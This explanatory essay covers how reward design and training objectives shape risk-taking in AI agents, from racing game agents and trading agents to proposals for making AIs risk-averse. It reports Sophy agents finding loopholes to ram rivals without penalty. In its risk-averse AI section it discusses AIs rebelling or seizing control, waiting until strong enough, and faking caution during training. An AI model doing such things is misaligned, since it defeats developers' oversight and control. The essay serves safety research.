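Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022, *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*) trained Sony's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, to beat four of the world's best players of a driving game. At first they rewarded progress around the track and penalised driving errors. The agent learned to follow any opponent that was fast enough, because this earned plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. They then added a reward for gaining ground on each nearby car and an equal penalty for losing ground. This reward grows with the distance gained and doesn't jump at the moment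 of passing, so it encourages overtaking without making a desperate move worthwhile for the last metre.

A designer who wants to keep a contest can reduce the incentive to take risks, for example by awarding prizes to more places or adding a small score term to the reward, like KataGo's. But if a developer trains agents on graded scores and then releases whichever one wins a single race, that selection favors risk-taking again.

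### Penalties that match the harm

Sophy also had to learn etiquette, which human stewards enforce by judging each collision. The agent could detect contact with another car but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several failed attempts to turn etiquette into a reward. When the team penalised every collision, early agents braked too cautiously and gave way to approaching cars. With very large penalties, an agent pulled off the road, waited for everyone to pass and then drove alone. The team next tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused, but the agents found loopholes that let them hit rivals without penalty. Just over a week before a public race in July 2021, they were still ramming opponents, and testers warned that the organisers would throw the agents out.

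The final version combined a small penalty for any contact with larger ones for clear offences. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, as impact energy does, so it roughly matched the harm. The small penalty closed the loopholes without making the agent too cautious. In the July race, Sophy's team committed two collision infractions and received one warning, while the human team committed one infraction. Sophy's team came close to winning that race and won the rematch in October.

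Wurman and colleagues also trained versions without some of the collision penalties, which drove much more aggressively. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those that trained against aggressive agents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive. A mixture of well-behaved opponents worked best, much as league training did for drones.

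Shrinking the prize is often easier than finding a penalty that outweighs it. For example, the drone reward used by Pasumarti and colleagues made a crash risk of up to 89% worth taking at the last gate. By the earlier formula, lowering that limit to 10% would require a crash penalty of 490 points, more than the 330 that a drone earns by leading the whole race. Such a large penalty might only teach a beginner that crashes constantly to avoid racing. Without the 50-point bonus for leading at the end of a lap, a penalty of 40 would achieve the same limit.

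### Objectives that count the worst outcomes

Graded rewards remove the incentive to gamble that a contest creates, but a risk-neutral agent will still accept a rare disaster if its usual gains are large enough. Suppose a policy gains 40 points 90% of the time and loses 200 the other 10%. It averages 16 points, so ordinary training would select it over a policy that always gains 10.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst quarter. For this policy, the worst quarter consists of the 10% of uses that lose 200 and another 15% that gain 40, so the CVaR is −56. Value at risk, a simpler measure, is only the outcome at the boundary of the worst quarter. Here that is a gain of 40, which doesn't reflect the losses of 200. The entropic objective with a negative β includes every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight.

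| Measure | Always 10 | 40 nine times in ten, otherwise −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 16 |
| Value at risk, worst quarter | 10 | 40 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 10 | −56 |
| Entropic objective, β = −0.01 | 10 | −29 |

CVaR and the entropic objective help only if the developer applies them to the score rather than to the win-or-loss result. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, neither objective ever prefers a policy that wins less often, however steady its scores are, so neither stops the agent from taking risks that raise its chance of winning.

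Someone also has to choose how much of the tail to count, or how negative to make β. In *Beyond Expectations*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) say these choices are usually ad hoc and propose comparing whole distributions instead, with a method related to comparing CVaR at every level at once. But often neither option is better at every level. For example, a sure 10 has a better worst case than an even chance of 8 or 14, but a lower average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* postpones the choice by training one model whose level of caution the user can set later.

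Rare failures are also hard to learn from. If a policy fails one time in ten and training samples eight answers per prompt, 43% of the groups of eight answers contain no failure.

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) apply both objectives to self-play preference training. Ordinary self-play averages an answer's chance of winning over all the opposing answers, so an answer with an even chance against each of them scores the same as one that always beats half and always loses to the rest. The risk-averse versions favour the first.

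The researchers tested the trained models on safety-related prompts and counted an answer as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and it was safer than the opponent's. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the win rate was 27.1% with one form of ordinary self-play and 37.1% with the best risk-averse version of it. They found no significant loss in how often the judge preferred the answers overall.

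That result is promising but uncertain. The test used 100 prompts, so the worst eighth contains only about a dozen, and the 37.1% figure comes from the best of five risk-averse settings. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, the five settings beat ordinary training by 0.2 to 5.0 points on the worst quarter of prompts. The method also guards against unfavourable opposing answers, while the test measured unfavourable prompts, so a gain was not guaranteed.

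### Limits on what an agent can stake

An operator can limit how much an agent can lose, however it was trained, by capping its spending, reducing its position sizes or requiring human approval for irreversible actions. In the slot-machine experiments, models rarely went bankrupt when every bet was $10. But a cap also blocks large actions that would have been good.

A limit must reduce the harm itself, not only the agent's share of it. Suppose a rule caps the loss from the fragile policy at 20. If the rule stops the damage at 20, the policy's average result rises from −9.2 to 8.8. If it only caps what the owner has to pay, the policy now looks profitable to the owner, but somebody else still loses 180 one time in ten.

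An operator can also reduce the average total loss from 9,200 points to 92 by permanently halting the fragile policy after its first failure. But this works only if the uses come one after another and somebody notices the failure. If 1,000 copies act at the same moment, about 100 will fail before anyone can react.

### When copies fail together

Copies of a policy may also all fail for the same reason. If 1,000 copies of the coin-flip policy each depend on a separate coin, their total averages 9,000 with a standard deviation of 285. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises to about 6,400. If they all depend on the same coin, the total is either 18,000 or 0.

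Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this problem in financial markets. They separated each trading agent's response to a mispriced asset from the rest of its behaviour. If that remaining behaviour has a variance of σ² for each of N agents, and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of its average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding more agents shrinks the first term but not the second. When seven language models faced the same 64 trading scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models couldn't bring it below 0.010. Models with higher scores on general benchmarks behaved more alike, while having the same developer made no clear difference. Buying agents from several companies may therefore give less protection than buyers expect. However, the 21 pairs compared came from only seven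 models, so the link with capability is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

Acting alike can be useful when the shared information is right. In a simulated market for one asset, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model then received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, prices in a market of only language models strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as prices in a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

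Three models are too few to show that greater capability caused the worse result. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment resembles a coordinated deception more than ordinary bad news. The agents weren't competing for a prize, so the danger can arise without a tournament. A winner-take-all prize might reduce it, since contestants would gain from results that differ from their rivals'.

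Limits on stakes can make copies of an agent behave more alike. Ross and colleagues explain that agents with the same starting cash and holdings hit their limits at similar times and then reacted similarly, even if different companies had built them. An operator with many agents should therefore vary their limits and their sources of information.

### Making agents risk-averse by design

A more ambitious idea is to train agents to prefer caution themselves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, is about an AI whose goals turn out to conflict with its developers' and which might try to seize control. Like a losing competitor who risks only disqualification, such an AI has little to lose. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying AIs to cooperate and training them to value each extra dollar less than the last.

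They suggest the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An agent that maximises the expected value of this function makes the same choices as one following the entropic objective with β = −0.01. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of gaining the whole universe by rebelling, and believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised if it cooperates. A risk-neutral AI would want 98% of the universe as payment, while an AI with this utility function would settle for about $394.

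An AI with this utility function accepts the same gambles whether it is rich or poor, so falling behind financially wouldn't make it reckless. But its caution has to be moderate. With the numbers above, the AI prefers a 51% chance of getting $394 by cooperating to a 99% chance of getting away with $10 by stealing. If the formula used a number above about 0.07 instead of 0.01, the AI would be too cautious to cooperate and would steal.

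This kind of caution gives up a lot of money when gambles are small and frequent. The AI would always take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Over 1,000 such choices, gambling every time would almost certainly earn more, by about $10,000 on average. Forethought suggests making the AI cautious only about its own resources. Its employer could then design its pay so that it takes sensible risks with a customer's money, as hedge funds do with their traders.

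Risk aversion can't restrain an AI that is almost sure a rebellion would succeed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that cautious AIs might simply wait until they were strong enough, and that a failed takeover would be far more convincing evidence of danger than a deal made in a laboratory. The reply was that people could pay a cautious AI to reveal its real goals, and that relying on a failed takeover for evidence is dangerous because an AI would attempt one only if it had some chance of succeeding. The commenter still thought risk-averse AIs would probably be better than risk-neutral ones, but worried that the most cautious might never accept a deal.

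The hardest question is whether an AI that learned caution on small gambles would stay cautious when it had an opportunity to seize power. Developers can't safely train on such opportunities, and an AI with hidden goals might fake caution during training. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and tested it on astronomically large ones. Forethought describes the generalisation as substantial but imperfect. The choices were hypothetical, and it is easier to answer a hypothetical question cautiously than to refuse a real opportunity.

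Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to behave like a character who is "risk-averse, not timid". They then tested the models in new formats, such as describing the odds in words or having the model act through a software tool. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on the original format. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too timid, turning down every favourable gamble in one test of whether it had learned the right degree of caution. All four models developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

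Some researchers would rather match an agent's caution to its user's. According to *Risk alignment in agentic AI systems*, most people are at least moderately risk-averse, but agents that copy reckless users could endanger others. Matching the user is therefore safest when the user bears the losses.

### Testing an agent before relying on it

A buyer can start by asking a model to choose between gambles. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The lowest sure amount a model will accept shows its attitude to risk, and 10 is neutral. Other versions changed the size of the payoff or who received it. Newer models were mostly close to risk-neutral, although Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

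A risk-neutral answer is only partly reassuring, because a risk-neutral agent will still gamble if only first place pays. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only even odds, which can't reveal how a model treats rare disasters, and they caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does in real tasks. A buyer should therefore also test the agent on the work it will actually do:

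1. Use the same model version, prompt, tools and spending limits as in deployment, since even a one-sentence persona can change how much risk a model takes.
2. Start the agent ahead, level, slightly behind and far behind, and assign these positions at random. The far-behind cases matter because ordinary play may rarely produce them.
3. Keep the task and the rivals the same and change only the prize. Tell the agent in some runs that its total score counts, in others that only first place counts, and in others that it only has to avoid coming last.
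4. Make sure that the agent always has a steady option and a more variable one with a lower average. Record legal gambles separately from broken rules.
5. Report the average of the worst 5% of results for each position and prize, next to the overall average and the win rate. Include losses to other people.
6. Run many copies at once on the same information, including some that is false, and measure how often they fail together.

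The number of runs limits what such a test can rule out. If an agent completes n runs without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so after 300 clean runs it could still be 1%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) offers a more efficient method, which searches for prompts that cause severe behaviour while tracking how likely those prompts are to occur. It found risky behaviour in all the models it tested, though it looked at only two kinds, one of which was producing far too much text.

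The pattern of bad results can help a buyer choose a remedy. If the worst results get worse only when first place is at stake, it may be enough to rewrite the agent's instructions to reward its score rather than its rank. If they are just as bad whatever the prize, the buyer needs tighter limits or a different agent. If single agents do well but copies of the same agent fail together, a more capable model may not help.
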